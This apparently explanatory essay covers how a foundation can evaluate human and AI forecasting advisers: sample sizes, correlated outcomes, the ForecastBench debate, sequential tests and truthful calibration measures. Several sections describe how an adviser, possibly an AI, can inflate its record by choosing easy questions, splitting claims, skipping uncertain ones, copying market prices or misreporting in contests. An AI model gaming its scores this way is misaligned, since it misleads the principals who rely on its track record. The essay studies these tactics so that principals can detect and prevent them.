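A difference of 0.01 is worth measuring because real differences are often about that size. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI models with superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding results in earlier tournaments. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model at that time. In the institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*,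 the difference was 0.017, which the institute equates with about a year of progress in AI.

Contest results can be just as fragile. *Learning to forecast* (2022) describes a contest to predict a German share index, temperatures and wind speeds. To see how much the ranking owed to luck, the organisers resampled the contest's weeks at random many times and recalculated the winner each time. The actual winner came first in 48.5% of these resampled contests and the runner-up in 31.8%. The organisers found this reassuring, and it is if the aim is to identify a strong forecaster, but less so if the aim is to tell which of the top two is better.

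### Projects that fail together

All the numbers so far assume that outcomes are independent, which they seldom are. A recession or a change of government can sink many projects at once, and so can a single false belief about why parents refuse vaccines. If every pair of n outcomes has correlation ρ, their average carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. For 200 outcomes and a correlation of 0.05, that is 200/10.95, or about 18.

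Even a correlation of 0.05 between project outcomes makes the success rate across 200 projects much more variable. If each project has a 30% chance of failing, learning that one has failed raises the chance for another only to 33.5%, but 200 projects make 19,900 pairs, and the small dependences add up. The overall success rate would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 if the projects were independent. A perfectly calibrated adviser could therefore easily see 60% or 80% of its "70%" projects succeed.

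Adding more projects with the same correlation doesn't help much either. The equivalent number of independent projects never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 20 here, so even thousands of projects would not give the foundation the equivalent of 520 independent ones. It would learn more by spreading its questions over different places, fields and years. If the 200 projects fell into 20 unrelated groups of ten, with the same correlation within each group, they would provide as much information as about 138 independent projects.

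A good or bad year distorts the comparison between two advisers less when they disagree in both directions. If the second is sometimes more optimistic than the first and sometimes less, a bad year helps it on some questions and hurts it on others. If it is always more optimistic, the comparison will depend largely on whether the year was good or bad.

### Rare disasters

The foundation might also ask the adviser for the chance that a vaccination drive will use a contaminated batch. Suppose the adviser always answers 0.1% and the true chance is 1%, ten times higher. After 200 drives, there is a 13% chance that no contamination has happened. Even one case would be weak evidence against the adviser's figure, because 200 drives would produce at least one case 18% of the time if 0.1% were right. The foundation could reject the figure at the 5% level only after suffering at least two contaminations,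 and the chance of that many in 200 drives is just 60%.

In practice the foundation will have far fewer than 200 such decisions. The highest-stakes advice tends to concern unusual situations, for which the track record is shortest.

An average can also hide a single ruinous error. In a record of 200 questions, one 99% forecast that turns out wrong raises an average Brier score of 0.15 by only about 0.004. The error would stand out more under the logarithmic score, but neither score depends on whether the failure wasted $4,000 or poisoned a village.

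One remedy is to weight each question by its stakes, but this makes the record less reliable. If 199 questions have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over nine questions. The foundation is probably better off reading the large errors one by one, alongside the average.

If a foundation wants a separate score for high-stakes advice, it has to choose the questions beforehand. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, stress that any condition for including a forecast should depend only on what was known when the forecast was made. A foundation that reviewed only the drives that ended in disaster would give the best marks to an adviser that predicted disaster every time.

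### Looking at the record as it grows

Few principals will wait for 520 answers before looking at the scores. They will check every few months and be tempted to act as soon as one adviser seems clearly ahead, but each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm caused by luck. Henzi and Ziegel simulated this with two equally good forecasters, 600 questions and a standard 5% test. When the user also checked after questions 150, 300 and 450, and stopped at any significant result, the false alarm rate rose to 12%.

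A principal can turn the test into a series of bets. Suppose the claim being tested is that the adviser who says 60% is at least as good as the one who says 70%. Under the Brier score, this means the true chance of success is at most 65%, the midpoint. The principal starts with $1 and bets against the claim on every project, multiplying the money by 0.70/0.65 = 1.077 after a success and by 0.30/0.35 = 0.857 after a failure. If the claim is true, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the betting goes on or how often anyone checks the total. The principal can therefore stop at $20 and reject the claim.

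The amount of money is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. If 70% is right, the bets have a 50% chance of reaching $20 within about 400 questions. For an 80% chance, the foundation would need nearly 800 questions, compared with 520 for a test with a single look, because it can look at the results at any time. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to test the calibration of a single forecaster.

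Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, also estimate how large the difference between two forecasters is. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance, so they use a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after each question. There is a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true average difference up to that point. The method doesn't assume that outcomes are independent or that the forecasters' skill stays constant. It tests which forecaster is better on average, which is more useful than Henzi and Ziegel's test of whether one forecaster is at least as good every time, because rejecting that claim shows only that the rival is sometimes better.

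One study compared probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds over ten seasons of American baseball, 25,165 games in all. The odds were better, but the study's confidence intervals showed this clearly only from about the 10,000th game. The two forecasts were often close. For the first game of the 2019 World Series, FiveThirtyEight gave the Washington Nationals a 37.9% chance of winning, and the odds implied 34.9%. Even an ordinary test needs about 6,900 games to detect a three-percentage-point error in probabilities near 50%.

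Baseball games also resolve within hours. When answers arrive late, Henzi and Ziegel split the forecasts into separate chains, so that each bet in a chain resolves before the next one begins, and then average the results. A foundation that asks for advice weekly and waits two years for each answer would need about 104 chains, with at most two forecasts in each. Two winning bets in the example turn $1 into $1.16, so the average could not get near $20. The foundation would do better to fix a date in advance and run one ordinary test on that date, allowing for projects that fail together.

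### The best of twenty

Choosing among many advisers creates a similar problem. If 20 advisers have no skill and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, provided their results are independent. The winner's lead is also likely to be exaggerated. With 200 questions and the same standard deviation as before, the best of 20 unskilled advisers would appear to beat the reference forecast by 0.012 on average, more than the real ten-point difference above.

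The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of advisers, so each must pass a 0.25% test. The foundation would then need about 1,120 questions instead of 520 to have an 80% chance of recognising a particular adviser with a true lead of 0.01. Alternatively, it can pick the leader from the old questions and test only that adviser on new ones. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) describes a third approach, which keeps a shortlist of forecasters that the evidence has not yet ruled out as the best and updates it as answers come in. A shortlist may be enough for a principal who can consult several advisers.

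*The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market prices supplied with the questions. After a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. Two entries, the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI, beat the price in uncorrected tests.

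Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are fair for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison group from the start. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system for topping the same leaderboard, largely because of the same answers, so its result still needs a correction or a fresh set of questions.

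### When the model behind the record changes

An AI adviser's track record belongs to a particular model with particular instructions and tools. The developer may replace any of these, so an AI adviser can change faster than a human one. If the foundation's 200 forecasts came from four successive models, with 50 from each, a test of one model's forecasts would detect the ten-point error only 19% of the time. Pooling all 200 would give a longer record, but it would describe a mix of the four models rather than any one of them.

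The Forecasting Research Institute gives models 500 questions every two weeks in ForecastBench, half taken from prediction platforms and half generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics. It waits 50 days after a model first takes part before listing it because, as Bastani and colleagues explain, it found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October.

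Fifty days is not very long, and the ranking can still change afterwards. By Dominus's account of the institute's analysis, about 70% of the models in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stay there. The institute also has a preliminary ranking, which, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post of July 2026, includes a model once 225 of its data-based questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. But many of those questions come from the same few sources, so a single jump in share prices could settle a good number of them together. And as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects, the questions that have resolved so far are mostly the short-term ones. (Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters.)

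The superforecasters have a short record too. Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 data-based ones for them, and they last took part in 2024. The overall score gives each kind of question equal weight, so it is about as noisy as a plain average over 206 questions. The institute could not distinguish Cassi's system from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), but with so few human forecasts, that result is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

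The foundation cannot copy the 50-day wait, because its projects take two years. At the rate of improvement that Bastani and colleagues estimated, about 0.016 Brier points a year, the best models would improve by about 0.03 in that time, more than the differences the foundation was trying to measure. Developers have the same problem on a smaller scale. FutureSearch (2026), a company whose forecasting agent has led live tournaments, calls live rankings the slowest feedback loop in AI and did most of its development on questions that had already resolved. Testing on resolved questions is much faster, but it works only if the model has no way of knowing the answers.

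If the old model is still available, the foundation can learn something about a new one without waiting for outcomes. It can give both the same open questions and compare their probabilities. If these differ by one percentage point on average, the models' Brier scores on those questions cannot differ by more than 0.02, and will probably differ by much less, so the old record remains a fair guide. If they differ by ten or twenty points, the foundation should start a new record.

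## Can an adviser earn a good record on easy questions, or with no knowledge?

A strictly proper scoring rule gives an adviser its best expected score for honesty on any question it answers, but doesn't affect which questions it answers. An honest adviser with belief q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 on questions it considers 95% likely and 0.24 on questions it considers 60% likely. An adviser can therefore cut its average score to a fifth by moving from hard questions to easy ones, without lying or learning anything. By comparison, a real ten-point advantage over a rival lowers the expected score by only 0.01.

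Two recent studies of AI forecasters suggest that a raw average score depends more on the questions than on the forecaster. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation to the question and 0.5% to which of seven models answered it, though seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely.

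### Easy, repeated and skipped questions

The simplest way to exploit this is to choose the topics. An adviser that proposes its own forecast questions can ask about permits, hiring dates and first-year budgets, and avoid asking whether children get vaccinated.

The adviser can also split one easy claim into many. Suppose it has answered ten hard questions with an average score of 0.24. It then forecasts, at 95%, that the health ministry will renew a national permit, and enters this as 90 separate questions, one for each district the permit covers. All 90 resolve together. If the ministry renews the permit, as it will 95% of the time, the adviser's average over 100 questions falls to 0.026. If the ministry refuses, the average rises to 0.84, but most principals will never see that happen. Counting the permit as one question would leave the expected average at about 0.22. The foundation could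 do this by averaging scores within each recommendation, then across recommendations.

An adviser can also improve its record by skipping uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster whose average score is p(1 − p) should answer only questions with a probability below p or above 1 − p. For an average of 0.15, p is about 18%, so the adviser should skip everything between 18% and 82%, even if it knows the exact probability. A forecast between 39% and 61% would worsen its average whatever happened. Each skipped question improves the average, which widens the range to skip. An adviser that cared only about its average would end up answering only the question it was surest of.

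### Copying a public forecast

A platform can remove the reason to skip questions by adding up points instead of averaging them, but forecasters then gain by answering everything, including questions they know nothing about. Suppose half of a large crowd says 60% and half says 80%, and a newcomer copies the average, 70%. Under the Brier score, if the event happens, the crowd's members lose 0.10 on average and the newcomer loses 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they lose 0.50 and the newcomer loses 0.49. Either way, the newcomer beats the crowd's average member by 0.01, which is the variance of the crowd's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen show that copying the average always works under this score. One of them, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, judged that someone who thoughtlessly copied the community's median could reach the top 100 within a few months.

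The same shortcut appears in AI forecasts. Bastani and colleagues report that when ForecastBench included market prices in its prompts, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On 26 of 122 questions, the forecast matched the price exactly.

A copied market price is a good forecast, and a principal without access to the market may find it useful. But the foundation can read public prices itself, and there will be no market price for its vaccination drive, so it needs a score that shows what the adviser adds.

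### Subtracting a reference

The obvious remedy is to subtract the score of a reference forecast, but the reference must suit the questions, so budget questions need their own base rate. Suppose the foundation instead uses its usual base rate of 60% for every question, and the adviser picks budget questions whose true chance is 95%. The average loss is then 0.17 for the reference and 0.0475 for the adviser, which gives the adviser an apparent advantage of 0.12. The adviser that could tell strong projects from weak ones beat the same reference by only 0.09.

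A peer score compares a forecaster with the other people who answered the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasters' written reasons, takes each forecast's score and subtracts the score of the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by different people. Metaculus compares the logarithm of a forecaster's probability with the average logarithm of the others' probabilities. Under either method, a forecaster gains little from questions that are easy for everybody, because the others do well on them too.

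But an adviser can still choose questions that the others forecast poorly, such as obscure ones that attract a few careless guesses. It can even make the careless guesses itself, from extra accounts. Peer scores also give little reason to improve a nearly correct consensus. If the crowd says 5% and the adviser knows the event won't happen, saying 0% gains it only 0.0025, so an adviser that wants a high average advantage would skip the question.

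Some researchers also divide by the spread of scores on each question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) does this to compare forecasters who chose their own questions. This is reasonable for analysing forecasts already made, but forecasters who knew about the division in advance would have a reason to misreport, as they would with skill scores that divide by the reference's loss.

Subtracting the market's score doesn't detect copying, either. If everyone answers the same questions, it lowers every average by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a developer of forecasting systems, makes this point and proposes another measure. It starts with a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone, then measures how much the logarithmic score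 improves when the forecaster's probabilities are added. A forecaster who only copies the market adds nothing. By this measure, leading AI models added about 0.001 per question and human superforecasters about 0.09, though the human figure comes from a single round. The measure is too noisy to rank individuals. When Vaticinus Research computed it on random halves of the questions, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for Brier scores.

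### Taking the choice away from the adviser

A principal can instead make every adviser answer every question. In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the organisers draw questions at random from a large bank, and every model must answer all of them. Developers originally got 1,000 questions 24 hours before the deadline, too many for a person to answer by hand in that time.

Some answers will still be missing, and the rule for filling them in affects whether advisers choose to answer. The organisers originally filled gaps on market questions with the crowd's forecast, which they conceded some would find too generous. Under that rule, an adviser that knows less than the crowd scores better by not answering. According to Dominus, the benchmark now fills gaps with 50% and requires models to answer at least 95% of the questions. Each skipped question then carries an expected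 penalty of 0.25, which is worse than an adviser with any relevant knowledge would expect from answering.

A similar problem arises when forecasters may join a question late. Good Judgment Open multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime for which they had a forecast in place. If a question resolved early, only the time it had been open counted as its lifetime. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question about an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen, the question resolves as "no" after a year. A forecast for those two weeks counts in full if the event happens but for only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks. Measuring the share against the planned lifetime fixes this, because the weights become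 equal and 10% is again the best answer. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during the government-funded tournament in which its methods became known, but that the other participants had voted against fixing it.

Requiring the adviser to answer every question doesn't help if the adviser wrote the questions. The foundation could write them itself, using the same templates for every project (how many children, by what date, at what cost). But writing good questions takes skill, and a principal who can't judge the advice may struggle. Using an AI system to write them is also risky. Good Judgment reports that in its trials, AI systems assumed data that didn't exist and wrote ambiguous conditions for resolving a question.

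Resolving many questions is expensive, but the foundation can resolve fewer by choosing at random which ones to score. With each recommendation, the adviser could state probabilities for ten template questions, and the foundation could then pick one at random to score. Since the choice doesn't depend on the adviser's answers, honest answers to all ten still maximize the expected score. After 200 recommendations, the foundation has had to resolve only 200 questions, and the average score on them is an unbiased estimate of the average over all 2,000. The estimate is as noisy as any based on 200 questions rather than 2,000, and each answer carries a tenth of the expected reward unless the foundation pays ten times as much per scored question.

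The foundation must draw the questions after the adviser has committed to its answers, or the adviser may take care only over the answers that will be scored. The foundation must also resolve every question it draws. If it quietly replaces awkward questions with convenient ones, the record will again consist mostly of easy questions. And if the adviser wrote nine of the ten questions as padding, the draw will pick padding nine times in ten.

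### Comparing advisers who answered different questions

Even a strict organiser can't make every adviser answer the same questions forever. A model released in 2026 can't make an honest forecast on a question that resolved in 2024. The usual solution is to estimate how hard each question was and correct for it. Suppose advisers A and B have these Brier scores:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
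| A | 0.04 | 0.20 | not answered | 0.12 |
| B | not answered | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

A's raw mean is far better, but B did better on the only question they both answered. We can adjust the scores by assuming that each is the sum of a question effect, which is the same for all advisers, and an adviser effect, which is the same on all questions. A scored 0.04 worse than B on Q2, so we set the adviser effects at +0.02 for A and −0.02 for B. The question effects are then 0.02 for Q1, 0.18 for Q2 and 0.32 for Q3, with an average of 0.173. Subtracting each question's effect from the score and adding back this average gives adjusted scores of 0.193 for A and 0.153 for B, so B now leads.

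Q1 and Q3 contributed nothing to the comparison, because each answer was used entirely to estimate that question's difficulty. The result therefore depends on one shared question, which is very weak evidence because single scores are noisy. If a third adviser, C, shares questions with B but not with A, the method can still compare A and C through B, but the errors in the A–B and B–C comparisons add up.

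The method also assumes that an adviser's advantage is the same on every question. If A answered Q1 because it knew the subject, and scored 0.04 where others would have scored 0.30, the calculation would attribute the low score to an easy question. Good forecasters may well choose different questions from bad ones, and *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) studies whether that choice carries information about ability.

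Item response models, which psychologists developed to compare pupils who sat different tests, are more flexible. *An IRT forecasting model* applies them to forecasts, estimating each person's expertise, each event's difficulty, and how well each event separates experts from others. A question that everyone answers with 99% then has little weight. But such a model must estimate more unknowns, so it needs more answers to shared questions. Unless it also describes how people pick their questions, it can still rate a question as easy when the people who picked it had a private advantage.

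### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench corrects for question difficulty in two ways. For questions generated from data series, it estimates question and forecaster effects as in the example above. For questions from prediction markets, it uses the market price's Brier score as the difficulty.

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has displayed the result as a Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √average Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. They called the index strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it depends only on the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake. As Murphy notes, the distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, so it hardly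 matters on a benchmark with hundreds.

Dominus found no entry that clearly beat the market price after correcting for the number of entries. Dominus also calculated that copying the price on the day forecasts were due would have scored 72.26 in August 2026. The prompts showed a slightly less accurate price from ten days earlier, and copying that one would have scored 70.93. About three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries (204 of 273) scored no higher than 70.93. When the benchmark's organisers ran the same models with and without the price, the typical score was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the models would have scored by copying the price exactly.

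Good Judgment, which has a commercial stake in how well the human forecasters do, raises several objections to comparing models with superforecasters. One is that some models merely copy market prices. This is true, but Dominus found that the superforecasters also saw a market price on every market question they were given, and sometimes mentioned it in their written reasons.

A more serious objection is that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while later models have answered different ones. Bastani and colleagues concede that GPT-4.5 answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the two can be compared only indirectly, through models in between. This matters most for the data-series questions. On market questions, forecasters can all be measured against the market price, but this works only if a forecaster's advantage over the price doesn't depend on the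 kind of question.

Dominus checked this and found that, on average, forecasters do best relative to the market when the price is near 50% and worst when it is near 0% or 100%. The gap between the best and worst results is 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, so an entrant who could choose the questions could gain a lot without extra skill. But among the 90 strongest entries the gap is only 0.013, and correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their score by just 0.0006. The adjustment seems adequate for this comparison, mainly because nobody chose the questions to exploit it. Dominus also reports the institute's own simulations, in which rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

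Good Judgment also complains about the working conditions, which no adjustment can correct for. The superforecasters had many questions and little time, and they worked alone, with about eight people on each question. The firm says that its basic service uses teams of at least 16. Developers can also now study the types of data-series question in advance. A respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. These are fair objections to treating the human score as the best that humans can do, but they don't affect comparisons between models that answered the same questions.

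The published index can also change even when nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the questions that had resolved by then were harder on average, and the index's scale shifts with their difficulty. Comparisons between two entries should therefore use figures from the same day.

### Contests with one winner

A leaderboard with a prize for first place rewards misreporting, as the earlier contest between two advisers did, and the incentive grows with the number of rivals. Suppose ten advisers all believe that a project has a 70% chance of success, and the one with the best score on it wins a contract. If all ten say 70%, each has one chance in ten of winning. If one says 100% instead, it has the best score whenever the project succeeds, so it wins 70% of the time. Even saying 60% would win 30% of the time,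 because that adviser would have the best score whenever the project failed.

Asking more questions weakens this incentive but doesn't necessarily remove it. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with ten yes/no questions and 35 forecasters. The most successful group was skilled forecasters who changed their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached the top five less often than any other group, including the unskilled. In another simulation, with 30 numerical questions and 100 forecasters, a forecaster who knew the exact distributions finished in the top five about 10% of the time, while some who were slightly wrong did so about 15% of the time.

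Organisers sometimes make the problem worse when they combine results. The contest in *Learning to forecast* summed each entrant's ranks across 15 categories, because errors are naturally larger in some categories than in others. Its organisers acknowledge that summing the raw scores would have given entrants clearer incentives.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty optimal. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of winning. With n advisers and scores between 0 and 1 (higher is better here, for instance 1 minus the Brier score), adviser i wins with probability

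1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − the average score of the others).

These probabilities add up to 1. Each adviser's chance of winning rises linearly with its own score, so an adviser who wants to win should maximise its expected score, which under a proper rule means reporting honestly. In the earlier example, where both advisers believe 70%, the lottery cuts the winning chance of the one who says 71% from 70% to 49.995%.

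The drawback is that skill raises an adviser's chance of winning only slightly. A perfect adviser competing against 19 others who are always certain and wrong would win only 2/20 of the time. A second version draws a winner for each question separately and gives the prize to whoever wins the most questions. Over 200 questions, the perfect adviser would win about 20 and each rival nine or ten, so the perfect adviser would usually take the prize. But this version makes honesty optimal only if the advisers believe that the answer to one question carries no information about the others. That condition may not hold for the foundation's projects, which can easily fail together.

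Lotteries also fail with advisers who care more about the title than the prize. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, but an AI developer that enters a benchmark for publicity is unlikely to agree. The foundation can avoid much of this problem by paying each adviser according to its own score. But it still has to choose whom to consult next, and advisers who want to be chosen will treat that as a contest.

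### Calibration without knowledge

An adviser might also pass a test without knowing anything, not even a price it could copy. Calibration is particularly easy to fake. Suppose an adviser gave ten projects a 70% chance of success and nine succeeded, so it looks underconfident. It can repair its record by giving 70% to three more projects that are certain to fail, which brings the success rate for its 70% forecasts to 9/13, or 69%.

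Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing can be well calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, provided it may randomise. Without randomness it can't guarantee this, because an opponent who knew its method could produce a failure whenever the forecast was 50% or more and a success whenever it was less, which would keep the forecasts badly wrong forever. Randomising prevents this because the opponent has to choose the outcome before seeing which forecast is drawn.

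In a simplified version of the method, close to one that Foster published in 1999, the adviser uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each forecast it keeps a running balance, which is the number of successes so far when it gave that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. The balance for 0% can't be negative and the balance for 100% can't be positive, so there are always two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a positive or zero balance and the higher one has a negative or zero balance. The adviser picks at random between these two, giving more weight to the one whose balance is closer to zero.

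Suppose the 60% group has had three successes too many and the 70% group one too few. The adviser says 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4. A success makes the first imbalance worse and the second better, and a failure does the opposite. With these weights, the two effects almost cancel whichever outcome occurs. The sum of the squared imbalances then grows by at most roughly 1 per forecast, apart from a small term due to the spacing of the scale. After 10,000 forecasts, the typical imbalance is therefore about √10,000 = 100, or 1% of the forecasts. A finer scale reduces the remaining error.

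The guarantee is weak for short records. For 200 forecasts, the same calculation allows an imbalance of about 14, or 7%. A calibrated forecaster of this kind also need not be able to tell likely successes from likely failures. Its Brier score will end up about as good as it would from stating the overall success rate every time, so a comparison with a good reference forecast would reveal this weakness.

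### Why a cleverer test may not help

Alvaro Sandroni's *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) shows that an adviser that knows nothing can pass a large class of tests, not only calibration. Suppose the foundation uses a test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and that an adviser that knows and reports the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then an adviser that knows nothing can also pass at least 95% of the time. The proof imagines a game between the adviser, who tries to pass, and an opponent who chooses the outcomes to make it fail.

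1. Let the opponent move first and announce how it will choose the outcomes, including any randomness. The adviser now knows the true probabilities. It can report them and pass at least 95% of the time, because the test is fair.
2. This is true for every plan the opponent could announce, however awkward.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and both may randomise, the order of moves doesn't matter. Whatever the adviser can secure by replying to the opponent's plan, it can also secure by committing to a randomised plan of its own first.
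4. So there is a random mixture of forecasting methods that passes at least 95% of the time against every possible sequence of outcomes. The adviser can use it without knowing anything about the projects.

The argument depends on the test being fair to every expert. The foundation can drop that requirement by demanding a Brier score at least 0.05 better than the reference. An expert on a series of fair coin tosses would then fail, since the best forecast is 50% every time, and step 1 would no longer work. That is probably acceptable for a principal who wants useful advice rather than proof of honesty, because the foundation can't do much with forecasts of pure chance, even when they are correct.

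A foundation can also compare two advisers with each other. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test can identify which of two advisers knows the true probabilities. For each adviser, the test multiplies together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If the informed adviser is right, the ratio of the ignorant adviser's product to the informed one's never grows on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, as with the bets against a false claim. The ignorant adviser can therefore build a large lead in logarithmic score only by luck. But one of the two has to be informed, or the winner may just be the less ignorant one. They must also disagree often enough to produce a verdict, and the foundation has to collect both forecasts at the same time so that neither adviser can copy the other.

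A principal can also limit which theories an adviser may hold. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) requires the expert to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and then tests that prediction. An informed expert passes, but an uninformed one can't be sure of passing. The test only has to be fair to experts whose theories allow such learning, so the opponent in Sandroni's game can prevent a guaranteed pass by choosing a plan outside that class. The foundation would have to believe that its projects follow learnable patterns, which is plausible for vaccination rates and less so for civil wars.

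The minimax theorem proves that a cheating strategy exists but doesn't show how to compute it. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Vohra construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. However, they designed that test to be hard to fool, whereas a forecaster can fake calibration by keeping just a column of running balances.

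### Calibration measures that don't reward lying

The usual measures of calibration can reward even well-informed advisers for lying. Suppose five projects each have a 60% chance of success and five have an 80% chance. An adviser that reports these chances has two groups of five forecasts, and luck alone produces an expected calibration error of 0.04 (the weighted average squared gap, as before). If it hides the difference and says 70% for all ten, the expected error is only 0.02, because random deviations cancel out more in a larger group.

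Nika Haghtalab and colleagues, in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), found that all the existing calibration measures for forecasts made one after another were far from truthful. In some simple situations, a forecaster could get almost no penalty by lying, while the penalty for honesty kept growing with the number of forecasts. Their alternative scores a random subset of the forecasts, chosen with a coin toss for each, so a forecaster who deliberately makes a new error to cancel an old one can't rely on both being counted. Honesty is then optimal up to a constant factor, so lying may still help somewhat. Mingda Qiao and Eric Zhao, in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), designed a related measure under which a small error also means that people who act on the forecasts could not have done much better by consistently reading the stated probabilities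 differently.

Jason Hartline, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu (2025) removed the remaining gap for the simpler case where the adviser makes all its forecasts at once and the outcomes are independent. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* splits the forecasts into two groups at a random threshold. For each group, it subtracts the number of successes from the sum of the stated probabilities and squares the difference. The measure is the sum of the two squares, averaged over all thresholds. Luck adds the same expected amount however the adviser sorts the projects, so only a real bias can raise the expected result. In the example, honest forecasts and ten forecasts of 70% both give an expected 2.0.

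The adviser no longer gains by hiding what it knows, but it doesn't lose anything either. To penalize hiding, the foundation still needs the Brier score, which averages 0.20 for the honest forecasts and a worse 0.21 for the ten forecasts of 70%.

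## What can be scored before a distant outcome arrives?

Some outcomes the foundation cares about take much longer than two years to observe, such as whether parents in the district still get their children vaccinated a decade from now. Delay weakens the incentive to be honest. If the foundation pays $100 × (1 − Brier score), misreporting by ten points costs the adviser $1 on average. If the payment comes ten years later and the adviser discounts future money at 10% a year, that dollar is worth 39 cents today. If the adviser also thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the foundation will still be keeping the record, it is worth 8 cents. Meanwhile, nobody learns from the adviser's mistakes, and the developer of an AI adviser will almost certainly have replaced it before the record exists.

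To get a score sooner, the foundation has to compare the forecast with something other than the final outcome.

### Milestones

The obvious thing to score is a forecast of an earlier event on the way to the goal. The foundation could ask the adviser for the probability that the drive will vaccinate 1,500 children within six months and score it with the Brier rule. The rule rewards honesty about the milestone, but the foundation still has to infer the chance of reaching 5,000 children in two years.

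Suppose one adviser gives the milestone an 80% chance. It gives the goal an 80% chance if the drive hits the milestone and a 30% chance if it misses, so its overall forecast for the goal is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%. A second adviser agrees about the milestone but has noticed that the first 1,500 children live near clinics and most of the others live a day's walk away. It gives the goal only a 40% chance after a hit and the same 30% after a miss, so its overall forecast is 38%. The two advisers would get identical milestone scores on this project and on a thousand like it, although their forecasts for the goal differ by 32 points. If the second adviser is right, the first's forecast for the goal is far too high despite its excellent milestone record.

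The foundation can estimate the link between milestone and goal from its old grants, but the link may not hold. Once grantees know that the foundation looks at the six-month count, they have a reason to vaccinate the nearest children first, and reaching the milestone is then weaker evidence about the remaining 3,500. It therefore makes sense for the foundation to ask for all three probabilities at the start. It can score the milestone after six months, and after two years it can check whether the adviser also understood the link.

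### A signal the principal already has

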